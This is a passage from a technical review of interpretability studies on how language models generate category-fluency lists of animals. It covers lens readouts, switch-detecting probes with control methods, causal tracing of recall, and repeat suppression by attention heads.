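$$v_{\text{shark}} = (1, 0, 0), \quad v_{\text{whale}} = (0.8, 0.6, 0), \quad v_{\text{pet}} = (0, 0, 1), \quad h = (3, 0, 1)$$

Each word's score is the dot product of its vector with $h$, which gives 3 for "shark", 2.4 for "whale" and 1 for "pet". The two highest-scoring words are "shark" and "whale", but "whale" scores highly only because its vector is similar to the one for "shark". Sparse decomposition with two vectors selects "shark" and "pet" instead, because their vectors together rebuild $h$ exactly.

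This affects how to interpret the top-25 count, though not the narrow claim that the count predicts switching. If whales, seals and squid all enter the top 25 because they resemble one active direction, a count of ten does not represent ten separate candidates, and may instead roughly measure how strongly the model represents water animals in general. The count would then fall when that representation weakened, whether or not the model was running out of animals.

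Shrinking the list to 15 or 5 tokens doesn't address the problem, because the strongest tokens can overlap just as much. Recomputing supply from the sparse decomposition would check this directly. If the results held, the idea of a pool of candidates would be more credible. If they didn't, the overall strength of the category would be the better description, although a sparse count could also fail to reproduce the results because it contains too few animals to vary much.

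The basis for using the number 25 in these models is also uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues estimated it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and left open whether smaller models have a comparable J-space. They also found almost no J-space content in the first third of Claude's layers. Yet in Gemma-2-9B, supply in the first fifth of the network correlated with switching at −0.37, almost as strongly as in the middle. Either Gemma-2-9B forms such representations much earlier, or a top-25 list can contain related words even in a model without anything like Claude's J-space.

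### Category labels before a switch

For the third measurement, Leckie and colleagues tracked the activation of category labels, such as "water", "pet" and "Africa". While a model was naming animals from a category, that category's label was more active than it was during unrelated clusters, especially in the middle layers. They then followed the labels across switches. The table gives the activation of the label for the category the model switched into, minus that of labels for unrelated categories, averaged over layers.

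| Position | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the switch | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.24 |
| One step before | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| At the switch | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| One step after | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The right label was already ahead before the switch in three of the four models, but behind in Qwen. In those three, the lead before the switch was only 7 to 18 percent of its size at the switch. Only the values before the switch can count as anticipation, because by the time the lead peaked, the new animal's name was in the model's input, and the word "shark" is enough to bring up "water".

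Those earlier values show that the model's state contains some information about what comes next in the list, but not that the model selects a category before it selects an animal. If "shark" and "dolphin" are likely next words, and their directions overlap with that of "water", the value for "water" will rise along with theirs. To test whether this overlap explains the rise, a researcher could remove the part of each label's vector that its member animals share and check whether the value for the remainder still rises. It would also help to know whether the label's value rises at an earlier layer than the animals' values do.

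Labels for other categories also tend to rise before a switch, though less, and then fall sharply when it happens. Leckie and colleagues suggest that the categories may compete, with the most active one winning and the others then suppressed. But the rival labels fall at the new animal's name, after the program has drawn it, so their fall cannot have determined which category won. It looks more like what Gurnee and colleagues found with lists they had written themselves, where a single colour word removed most of the animals from the readout.

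The rise of several labels before the draw could mean that the model spreads its probability over more categories when the current one weakens, as a general shift towards exploration would require. But an average over many switches can't establish this. If the model favoured only birds before some switches and only pets before others, both labels would still rise in the average. The activations of all the labels at individual commas would show whether several categories are active at once.

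### Depletion and the decision to leave

Foraging theory predicts that a searcher will become more likely to leave as a patch runs low, and the supply results fit that prediction. But the suppression of repeats could produce the same pattern on its own, by leaving fewer members of the category to draw from. Suppose each unnamed member of the current category has a weight of 1, all animals outside the category have a combined weight of 4, and the program draws in proportion to weight. With a supply of $n$, the probability of a switch is

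$$P(\text{switch}) = \frac{4}{n + 4}$$

The probability of a switch is 40 percent when six members of the category are left, 57 percent with three, 80 percent with one and 100 percent with none. It rises faster as members run out, even though no mechanism monitors how many are left or changes strategy. The random walk that reproduced the human pattern had no such mechanism either.

The draw has something in common with the marginal value theorem, since it compares what is left in the category with everything outside it. But the comparison covers only the next word, and no part of the supply measure represents what the other categories would yield over several steps.

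A low supply could also be an effect of the coming switch. The J-space has a fixed number of places, so each animal that enters from a new category pushes another token out. In the earlier example, "crab" disappeared as "dog", "rabbit" and "hamster" arrived. If the model was already turning to pets for some other reason, such as a strong association between seals and dogs, supply would fall just before the switch without causing it. The order of events could help distinguish these explanations. If depletion causes the switch, unnamed water animals should fade before other animals take their places, but if the switch is already under way, the pets should gain strength first.

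Leckie and colleagues also steered the models with J-lens directions for animals and labels, but pushing a model towards pets doesn't test what happens when it runs short of water animals. The missing experiment would suppress several unnamed water animals early in a cluster and measure whether the model leaves the category sooner. As with the suppression of repeats, some increase in early switching is inevitable. A further increase would be evidence for a decision if animals outside the category also became more likely relative to the water animals that weren't suppressed.

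## Training probes to detect switches

A lens can miss a tendency to leave a cluster if no word stands for that tendency. A linear probe doesn't need such a word, because it is trained on steps labelled as switches or non-switches. If one direction in the residual stream predicts switches out of many different categories, the model represents something more general than "a pet comes next". Whether this can be interpreted as a decision to leave the cluster depends largely on the data and the controls.

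### Building a probe

In the list "dog, wolf, shark", a researcher can record the residual stream at the comma after "wolf" or at "shark". Leckie and colleagues trained separate probes for the two positions.

An activation in Gemma-2-9B consists of 3,584 numbers, while 100 lists of 36 animals contain only about 3,500 steps. With so many numbers per step, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Both fluency studies therefore began with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Leckie and colleagues kept the first 30 directions. But PCA doesn't use the labels, so if most of the variation reflects which animal came last and very little reflects a tendency to switch, those 30 directions may omit that tendency.

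The classifier itself is a logistic regression. Let $h$ be the activation, $\bar h$ the average activation and $W$ the matrix whose columns are the 30 directions. Then

$$z = W^\top (h - \bar h), \qquad P(\text{switch}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta^\top z + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the 30 weights in $\beta$ and the constant $b$ so that switches get high probabilities and other steps get low ones. Regularisation adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, which keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones. Because $\beta^\top z$ equals $(W\beta)^\top(h - \bar h)$, the probe uses a single direction in the residual stream, $d = W\beta$. The further an activation lies along $d$, the higher the probability the probe assigns to a switch.

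Steps from one list resemble each other, so a list should not supply both training and test steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, followed this rule when they trained probes on models' step-by-step reasoning, and they chose the strength of the penalty from the training data alone. Separating lists may not be enough when they all come from a single model, because many may open with the same animals, and identical text produces identical activations. Leckie and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the data into five parts so that no category appeared in both training and test.

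The last step is to compute the AUC at each layer. Accuracy would be misleading because Gemma-2-9B switches at only 29 percent of steps, so a classifier that always predicted "no switch" would be right 71 percent of the time. Its AUC, however, would be 0.5. Picking the best of 20 layers by test score also makes a probe look slightly better than it is.

### Human lists and artificial contrasts

The two studies obtained very different results:

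| Study | Lists | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacosse and colleagues | Human | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 |
| | Human, best result | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 |
| | Contrastive, neutral prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 |
| | Contrastive, prompt to stay in the category | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 |
| | Contrastive, prompt to leave it | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 |
| Leckie and colleagues | The model's own, at the comma before the animal | Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 |
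| | The model's own, at the animal | Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 |

On human lists, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model did little better than guessing, and much worse than the 0.751 that Lacosse and colleagues got from the probability of the animal named. One likely reason is that people, not the model, decided where to switch, so the low score doesn't show that the model lacks a switch signal of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists concluding from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property as an inappropriate use of probes.

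Lacosse and colleagues then exaggerated the contrast. From each human list they took two excerpts, one with a switch and one without. They replaced the next animal with the one in the norms least similar to what came before for the switch, and the most similar for the other excerpt. They measured similarity by the cosine between word vectors from GloVe, a program that derives the vectors from how often words occur together. A probe trained on these excerpts separated the two kinds almost perfectly. If a probe's scores for switches and other steps follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.57 corresponds to a gap of 0.25 standard deviations between their mean scores, and an AUC of 0.96 to a gap of 2.5 standard deviations.

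Lacosse and colleagues say they aimed to isolate a core mechanism of the fluency task. But the model had not chosen these animals, so the excerpts contain no search decision by the model for a probe to detect. The new labels also depend directly on word similarity. A classifier without any language model, given only the GloVe similarity used to select the animals, would score close to 1. Language models represent which words are related, so a probe on their activations should do nearly as well. The selection also removed all the steps of intermediate similarity, which are the hardest to classify and make up much of a natural list.

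The probe may have had an even easier cue in the animals' names. A few rare animals with unusual vectors could be the least similar to almost everything, so the same names would repeatedly be labelled "switches". Lacosse and colleagues tested on a random 20 percent of the data, so a probe could learn these names in training and recognise them in the test. A classifier that saw only the last animal's name would show how well names alone predict switches.

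The probe might instead detect surprise, since a very dissimilar animal is usually unexpected. The three prompts make this testable, because one asks the model to leave the category, which makes a similar animal the unexpected one. A probe trained with the neutral prompt should still work with this prompt if it detects similarity, but its AUC should fall below 0.5 if it detects surprise.

### Before the animal and at it

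In Leckie and colleagues' study, the probe scored higher at the animal (0.87, at layer 16) than at the comma before it (0.72, at layer 26). The lower score is more informative because it comes from before the program draws the next animal. At "shark", attention can bring in information about "wolf", and those two words and the category norms are enough to determine the label. The 0.87 therefore shows that the middle layers register a change of subject after it has happened, and the state at "shark" cannot have caused the switch to "shark". Because the test categories were new to the probe, it must have learned something more general than a list of particular animals.

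Randomness limits how well any probe can do at the comma. Suppose the model's probability of switching is 10 percent at half of the commas and 50 percent at the other half, for an average close to Gemma-2-9B's 29 percent. Of 100 commas of each kind, 10 and 50 will lead to switches. A random switch then comes from the second group with probability 5/6, and a random non-switch from the first with probability 9/14. If a probe identified the two groups without error, its AUC, counting ties as half, would be

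$$\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{9}{14} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{5}{14} + \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{9}{14}\right) \approx 0.74$$

A result of 0.72 could be close to the best possible or well short of it, depending on how much the model's switching probability varies. A researcher can estimate the best possible result by summing the output probabilities of all the animals that would leave the category and using that total as the score.

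This also makes an AUC above 0.5 less surprising. By the last layer, the activation at the comma determines the probability of every possible next token, so it must contain information about switching. The probe adds evidence that, well before the last layer, a single direction carries some of this information across categories.

The AUC at the comma was fairly constant across layers, though. If the model worked out the decision to switch step by step, it should be easier to detect in later layers. A constant AUC would be consistent with the probe detecting a simpler property that is available from the early layers, such as position in the list.

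### The rise through a cluster

As the models named more animals in a cluster, their activations at the commas moved further along the switch direction. Leckie and colleagues related the position along this direction, averaged over layers, to the number of animals left in the cluster. The slopes ranged from −0.08 in Llama-3.2-3B to −0.32 in Gemma-2-9B, and all five were statistically significant. The researchers compare this rise to brain-imaging results showing that activity in people's posterior cerebellum and hippocampus increases the longer they stay in a cluster.

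Some of the rise follows from training the probe to separate the last comma of a cluster from the earlier ones, so the last comma should have a high value along the probe's direction. If the values at four successive commas were 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best-fitting line would have a slope of −0.3 per remaining animal, even though the value changes only at the last comma. Repeating the analysis without the last comma would show whether the earlier values rise too.

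Averaging across clusters can also make a flat signal look like a gradual rise. Only long clusters have commas that are many animals away from a switch. If activations lie lower along the direction throughout long clusters than in short ones, the average will rise towards the switch even though no single cluster changes. Comparing clusters of the same length would avoid this.

List position could also cause the rise, because a probe that partly detects how many animals have been listed will score higher with each one. Plotting the signal across several consecutive clusters could distinguish the two explanations. After a switch, a signal tied to the cluster should drop and start climbing again, while one tied to list position should keep rising.

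Mehrafarin and Konstas faced the same problem. They copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and trained a probe to predict which activations would produce the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. They therefore trained two kinds of control probe. For the first, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe could predict the label only from position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between activations and labels.

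| Labels | AUC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position evidently explains little of these probes' success. A researcher could easily apply the shuffled control to animal lists by shuffling the labels of the tenth step across all the lists, then those of the eleventh, and so on. If a probe trained and tested on the shuffled labels reached 0.65, position could account for much of the 0.72.

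*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a variant that moves all the labels from one sequence to another, which also preserves the spacing between labels. On a task with two equally common answers, its control probes stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent accuracy, while the real probes reached at least 99.97 percent. With animal lists that start the same way, such a control could score well above chance because many of the moved labels would still be correct.

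### Controls for words, categories and architecture

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test whether a probe detects a property or merely memorises words. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on these labels. When they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its extra capacity hardly improved part-of-speech accuracy but greatly increased memorisation.

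The equivalent for fluency lists is a fixed random label for each animal. This control would be most useful for a random split like the one Lacosse and colleagues used, where the same animal can occur in both training and test. With held-out categories, a probe has few chances to memorise the test animals, so the control should score near 0.5 whether or not the real probe relies on some other shortcut. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that random labels for each word create a task that looks nothing like natural language and that a pure memoriser solves best. A control therefore tests only for the shortcut it preserves, so position and word identity need separate controls.

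Probes can also be compared with classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94.0 percent of the time, and a classifier based on short word sequences was right 86.0 percent of the time. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe scored 60.5 percent and the best text classifier 38.6 percent. The words alone were therefore enough for most of the probe's success on ordinary requests, and only the results on misleading requests clearly showed that the activations held information beyond the wording.

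Animal lists naturally contain similar animals from different categories and dissimilar animals from the same category. Horse and zebra are similar, but the step between them is a switch if the norms list horse only as a farm animal and zebra only as an African animal. Ostrich and hippopotamus are dissimilar, but both are African animals, so the step between them is not a switch. A probe that classifies such pairs correctly must detect more than similarity. For a probe at the comma, the text classifier should receive only information from the text before the comma: the last animal, the similarity of the last two animals, the list position and the number of animals already named from the category.

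Holding out whole groups of data can change a result considerably. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that estimated people's proficiency in a foreign language. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on data like their training data but by only 0.043 on other data, apparently because they had relied on cues such as language and topic. Leckie and colleagues' held-out categories guard against this kind of error, but a switch always involves two categories. If the training data include switches from pets to sea animals and the test data include switches from farm animals to sea animals, a probe could succeed by detecting that a sea animal is likely to come next. Complete separation requires leaving out every switch between a training category and a test category.

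An untrained network tests whether training matters at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found meaningful activity in a dead fish. Its experiments include probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, another early language model. Probes at every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random weights still mix the input words into the activations, and a probe can pick up on those words. The test compares the score of the trained model, $T$, with the scores $T_b$ of $B$ random copies:

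$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

For a fluency study, the researcher would feed the trained model's lists into the random copies, which can't write their own. A random network has not learned that sharks and dolphins are related, so on held-out categories a probe trained on it should fail to detect a change of subject at the animal. If the probe still predicted switches at the comma, the likely cause would be list position or some feature of the words. Neither fluency study reports a control with shuffled labels or untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the 0.72 depends on what the model learned about animals.

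### Present but perhaps unused

Even a probe that passes all of these tests shows only that the activations contain information about switching. Barez and colleagues point out that some of the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later layers. For example, a model might represent how many pets it has named as a by-product of suppressing repeats, but choose the next animal without using that number. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for causal experiments.

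Amnesic probing is one such experiment. It removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{d^\top h}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

and then lets the model continue. If this changes the pattern of switching more than removing a random direction does, the model probably uses something along $d$. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the same information may exist in other directions or reach the output by another route. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, which states that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". Training a new probe on the altered activations would show whether the information is still there.

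Leckie and colleagues instead added the switch direction to the activations, which did alter how often the models switched. This evidence supplements the tests on held-out data but can't replace them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) judged probes for true and false statements by whether they predicted the labels, whether they generalised and whether changing the activations along their directions affected the output. One probe met the third criterion but failed the other two. A direction that changes the switch rate could likewise predict poorly when the model switches by itself.

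## Tracing how items are recalled and repeats are suppressed

Researchers trace a model's output back to particular attention and MLP layers to find which parts of the network supply the next animal and which keep "dog" from appearing twice. A probe can detect that the model is about to leave a cluster, but it doesn't show which parts do these jobs. Researchers developed the tracing methods on single facts, such as which city a landmark is in, and later extended them to short lists.

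### Recall of a single fact

One influential idea is that MLP layers act as a store of associations. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP layer, leaving out constants, as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the input $x$. The function $f$ sets negative responses to zero, and the layer adds each value $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to its key's response. In a 16-layer model, graduate students read the texts that most strongly activated each of 160 keys. They found at least one clear pattern for every key, such as text about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value. Even in this small model, recall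 combined many values instead of retrieving a single one.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which layers a particular fact depends on. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researcher saves all the activations.
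2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one saved activation back.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer $o$ that it recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

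In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that the state at the end of a subject's name then comes to represent many related words as it passes through the layers. For "Iron Man", the readout included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling ten early MLP layers reduced the share of related words in the readout by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the part needed to answer the question. In 68 percent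 of queries, the model's answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the end of the prompt.

Later work, however, found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where a fact can be edited. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that in GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well an edit worked, and the tracing results added only 0.1 percentage points. Recall is also spread across layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for a minimal set of layers that must process a name before the model can recall a given fact about it. The sets usually contained several layers, often with gaps, and for about 80 percent of facts a second, deeper set also worked. A model may therefore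 still recall a fact after a researcher removes a component it normally uses.

Models also differ in which layers matter most for recall. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, concluded that early attention layers matter more than MLP layers in Qwen models, but their tests gave conflicting results. Cutting out the most important attention layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the tracing effect by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for the most important MLP layer. Early attention proved important only when they blocked five layers in a row. Even within the Llama family, the 8-billion-parameter model relied mainly on early MLP layers and the 3-billion-parameter model on early attention. Leckie and colleagues studied animal lists from five models, including these two Llama models and a Qwen model, so recall may work differently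 across the five.

### Three cities, songs or films

A question such as "Name some cities in China" has many right answers, and the model has to list several without repeating any. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. The models always chose the most probable token, and a list counted as correct only if all three answers were correct.

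| Task | Subjects | Llama-3-8B correct | Mistral-7B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities of a country | 168 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 12.6% | 9.9% |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.6% | 11.0% |

The low scores for songs and films partly reflect obscure artists, outdated data and strict marking. "Mission: Impossible", for example, counted as wrong if the database had only the title with its subtitle. Yan and Jia analysed only the correct lists, at least 116 for each model and task. Their results therefore describe mostly well-known subjects and cases where the model avoided repeating itself, so they can't show what goes wrong when it fails.

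Their measurements favour the explanation that a model produces such a list by bringing up all the answers every time and then pushing down the ones it has already given. The alternative they considered is that the model first identifies its earlier answers and directs its attention away from them, so that those answers never become candidates again.

### Reading what each component adds

Yan and Jia first applied the unembedding matrix separately to the output of each attention layer, $a_l$, and each MLP layer, $m_l$, at the position just before an answer:

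$$\text{scores}(z) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(z), \qquad z = a_l \text{ or } m_l$$

This method decodes only what one component adds to the residual stream, whereas the logit lens decodes the whole stream. Norm always uses the scale of the final state, so the contributions of the starting vector and all the components add up to the final scores.

In the middle layers, attention raised the score of the subject, such as the country's name. From the middle layers on, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLPs lowered the scores of answers already given.

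Yan and Jia's evidence that the MLPs promote all the answers has two weaknesses. First, they count a positive score as promotion, but probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. An MLP layer that added 2 to every token's score would count as promoting every token, yet it would change none of the probabilities. Second, they tracked only the subject and the three answers that the model went on to give, so their data don't show that MLPs promote "all possible answers". It would help to know the scores of Chicago, a right answer that the model didn't give, and Toulouse, a wrong one.

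The evidence for suppression is better because it compares old answers with new ones. In the late layers, attention lowers the old answers while raising the new ones. Negative outputs could also have another cause. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, layers routinely reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, especially at numbers and punctuation. But this effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and it doesn't obviously explain why old answers would fall while new ones rise.

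### Separating the effects of different words

Yan and Jia next used causal tracing to find out which words in the text matter. They added noise to the subject or to the earlier answers. In both cases, restoring attention or MLP outputs recovered about 0.55 or more of the next answer's probability at the best positions, so the model evidently needs both kinds of word. But noise on an earlier answer such as "Los Angeles" could lower the probability of "San Francisco" by letting the model repeat Los Angeles or by removing a cue to other cities, and causal tracing alone can't distinguish these two effects.

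Token Lens, a method of their own, can help because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions and so splits exactly by source. For a set of tokens $t$, such as those of "Los Angeles", the contribution of layer $l$ with $n$ heads is

$$b_{l,i}(t) = \sum_{j \in t} p_{l,i,j}\,v_{l,i,j}, \qquad b_l(t) = W_{O,l}\,\big[\,b_{l,1}(t);\,\dots;\,b_{l,n}(t)\,\big]$$

Here $p_{l,i,j}$ is the weight that head $i$ gives to token $j$, $v_{l,i,j}$ is the information the head copies from that token, and $W_{O,l}$ is the matrix that combines the heads. Unembedding $b_l(t)$ shows which words' scores the model directly raises or lowers by attending to those tokens.

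An MLP layer has no such sum to split, so Yan and Jia used attention knockout. They set the weights from the last position to the tokens in $t$ to zero in every head and layer, ran the model again, and compared the new MLP output $m'_l$ with the original:

$$\Delta_l(t) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(m_l) - W_U\,\text{Norm}(m'_l)$$

If the difference for "Seattle" is positive, the MLP layer had been using the tokens in $t$ to raise "Seattle".

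Geva and colleagues' original 2023 version of knockout blocks attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time, before the model turns its attention scores into weights. The remaining weights then grow until they again add up to one. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the subject and 0.4 to everything else, blocking the subject raises the 0.4 to 1, so every other word has two and a half times its usual influence. Yan and Jia's version leaves it at 0.4, so the other words keep their usual influence but the head's total output is unusually small. Neither version stops information from reaching the last position through other positions. If a colon after "U.S.A." already carries information about the country, the last position can still get it from the colon.

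### One query through the layers

Yan and Jia illustrate the process with the query "cities of the U.S.A." and the answers Los Angeles, San Francisco and Seattle. The table shows how the model produces the third answer. The layer numbers are averages over both models and all three tasks, so they give the usual order of events and are not measurements of this query.

| Layers | Component | Effect |
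|---|---|---|
| Early | MLPs at "U.S.A." and at the two named cities | Build up information about these names |
| Middle | Attention to "U.S.A." | Carries the country to the last position |
| Middle to late | MLPs at the last position | Raise all three cities |
| About 25 | Attention to "U.S.A." | Raises the cities slightly |
| From about 28 | Attention to the earlier words | Lowers Los Angeles, San Francisco and "U.S.A." itself |
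| From about 28 | MLPs at the last position | Lower the two named cities further |
| Last few | Attention and MLPs | Raise the cities again, especially Seattle |

The cities already named lower their own scores through attention, but knocking out attention to them also weakened the MLPs' support for new answers. So "Los Angeles" helps bring up "Seattle", though less than "U.S.A." does. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses work from the earlier answers.

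Yan and Jia also acknowledge that their methods can't distinguish where the model recalls a city from its weights from where it merely strengthens a city already in the residual stream. The late MLP layers could be doing either. The model also seems to compensate when a component is blocked. When they blocked the last position's attention to itself, the MLPs raised the answers more, so the drop in the final output would understate what that attention normally does.

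### Finding an item and avoiding a repeat

This invented example shows how recall and suppression can combine by simple addition.

| | Los Angeles | San Francisco | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after recall | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Probability at that stage | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Late suppression | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Final score | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Final probability | 5% | 2% | 94% |

Until the last layers, the model's strongest candidate is a city it has already named. A readout from the middle layers would therefore show named items near the top even if the model almost never repeats them. This may be one reason why words a model has already read remain in the J-space. The late change in the strongest candidate also means that finding candidates and ruling out repeats are separate operations, and that either can fail while the other works.

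Evidence from training supports this separation. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 32 percent of cases, worse than guessing, because some attention heads already copied the repeated name. At that stage, the head that later suppresses this name gave less than one percent of its attention to the repeated mention. Transplanting the mature version of this head into the early model produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement seen by the end of training, depending on model size. Copying and suppression thus develop at different times and depend partly on different heads, at least for names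 already in the text.

A similar division of labour appears in a very different task, solving small algebra puzzles. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes a transformer in which several attention heads build up a set of possible answers and several build up a set of answers to eliminate. The model's answer comes from the difference between the two sets.

Suppression isn't automatic, however, because repeating a word is sometimes appropriate. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports that certain attention heads in Llama-2-7B attended strongly to an earlier item in sentences that called for repeating it, but not in control sentences. A repeat in an animal list could therefore result from either weak suppression or an overly strong copying mechanism. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) likewise concludes that several mechanisms can produce the same repetitive loop.

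### From three answers to a long list

With three answers, the model has at most two to suppress, but a list of animals can have 60. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so spreading attention over more animals leaves less for each. Suppose a head lowers each named animal's score by 10 times the weight it gives that animal. If it attends equally to 5 animals, each score falls by 2, which cuts the odds of a repeat to about 14 percent of what they were. With 40 animals, each score falls by only 0.25 and the odds are still 78 percent of what they were, so a head that worked this way would fail on long lists.

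An attention head can suppress repeats selectively. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined one head in GPT-2 Small that looks back at an earlier word when the preceding layers are about to predict it again, and then lowers that word's score. This accounts for at least 76.9 percent of what the head does on ordinary text. In an animal list, such a head could attend only to the few named animals that are strong candidates at that moment. It is still unclear whether Llama or Mistral works like this, because Yan and Jia added up all the heads in a layer instead of examining each one. One could check whether a named animal receives more attention at a comma when its score in the middle layers is higher.

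Suppression may also affect answers that the model hasn't given yet. Yan and Jia measured only the first token of each answer. If the model suppresses "San" after naming San Francisco, San Diego becomes less likely too. In a list of animals, naming "sea lion" could also make "sea horse" less likely, and the model would seem to be using up a cluster faster than it is.

Related animals could be suppressed even if they share no token with the named ones. The vector that attention writes into the residual stream to lower "shark" also lowers any word whose unembedding vector points in a similar direction. Suppose "seal" has an overlap of 0.2 with each of four named sea animals, and the model subtracts 3 units along each of their directions. The score of "seal" then falls by 4 × 0.2 × 3 = 2.4, which cuts its odds against an unrelated animal to about a tenth. The named animals also raise the scores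 of their relatives through the MLPs, as Los Angeles does for Seattle. If this effect is stronger at first and the suppression catches up as the cluster grows, the model would leave the cluster without tracking how many members remain. This would be a different explanation for the loss of candidates that Leckie and colleagues observed before switches. Token Lens and knockout could test this hypothesis by measuring how the named animals affect the unnamed members of their cluster.

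Yan and Jia's study can't settle such questions because their lists end after three answers, they didn't sort the answers into clusters, and they had no switches to analyse. Nobody appears to have extended their analysis to longer lists, or to have traced a switch between categories to particular attention heads or MLP layers. Leckie and colleagues come closest, but their readouts, probes and steering find signals in the residual stream without showing which components wrote them. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) traces list processing to individual heads, but its task is to select items from a list in the prompt, which doesn't require searching memory.

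The same tools could also test fairly directly the foraging model of Hills and colleagues, in which a person follows a local cue (the last animal) within a cluster and falls back on a global cue (the category) when switching clusters. The last animal in a model's list and the word "animals" in the prompt are separate tokens, so a researcher could measure at every comma how much each contributes to the candidates for the next animal. If the model changes cues in this way, the last animal's contribution should shrink relative to that of "animals" before a switch. As with the token probabilities, the comparison should use switches and non-switches that follow the same animal.

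## Steering activations to test what causes a switch

Lenses and probes can find signals that predict a switch, but such a signal may only track something like list position and have no effect on switching. Steering tests this by pushing the model's activations along the signal's direction. Leckie and colleagues ran two such experiments on animal lists, one pushing models towards a particular category and the other pushing them towards or away from switching in general.

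### The size of the push

Both experiments use the same formula:

$$h'_{L,t} = h_{L,t} + s\,r_L\,d_L$$

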